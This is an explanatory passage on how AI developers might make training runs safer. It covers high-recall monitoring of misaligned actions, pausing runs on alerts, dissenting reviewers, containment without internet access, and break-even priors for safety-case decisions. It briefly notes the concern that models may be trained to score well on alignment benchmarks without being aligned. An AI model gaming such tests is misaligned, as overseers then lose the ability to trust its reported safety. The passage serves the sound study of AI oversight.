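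The guidelines cover training, containment, monitoring and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend a monitoring system with high recall, meaning it misses few misaligned actions. They also recommend automatically pausing a training run in response to some alerts. This resembles the quarantine, because interrupting a run may be worthwhile to avoid a serious incident, even if many alerts are false.

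*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, adds that another staff member must write a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and assessing the risk independently. The training team must respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists and praises similar requirements, but worries about relying on a list of known risks.

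None of these three accounts mentions a prior probability that a model is safe, or a posterior probability that the reviewers require before approving a run. The misbehaviour rates in the GPT-6 Astra system card don't provide a prior either, because they are test results.

OpenAI expresses something like a prior in words. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes alignment as less certain during training than later, so at that stage the company relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems. OpenAI also says it should train frontier models without live internet access. In the decision rule, containment reduces L, the loss if the model turns out to be unsafe, and so reduces the confidence needed to continue. This holds even if nobody knows how common unsafe models are, but only as long as the containment works.

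Others doubt that developers can yet make the kind of claim a safety case needs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or refute. She notes that they report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If it has, k is high and the results are weak evidence whatever the prior.

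In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) says he thinks nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so safety cases will probably rest on "unprincipled judgements" made under pressure to continue. He would prefer rules that don't depend on assessing each model, such as waiting six months before using a new model for AI research. Such a rule doesn't require a prior about each model, but choosing it still requires judging how dangerous such models are likely to be.

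A break-even prior, the lowest prior at which the evidence would support a claim, would help reviewers see what they disagree about. Suppose a training team claims to be 99% sure that a run is safe, and its critic agrees that the test results have a likelihood ratio of 20. To justify that claim, the team needs a prior of about 83% that the run is safe. If the critic thinks that only half of such runs are safe, she should be about 95% sure after seeing the results. The reviewers can ask the team to justify the higher prior, or they can strengthen the containment until 95% is enough. Writing down a prior would not make these judgements well founded, though, and an invented figure could give a false impression of precision.
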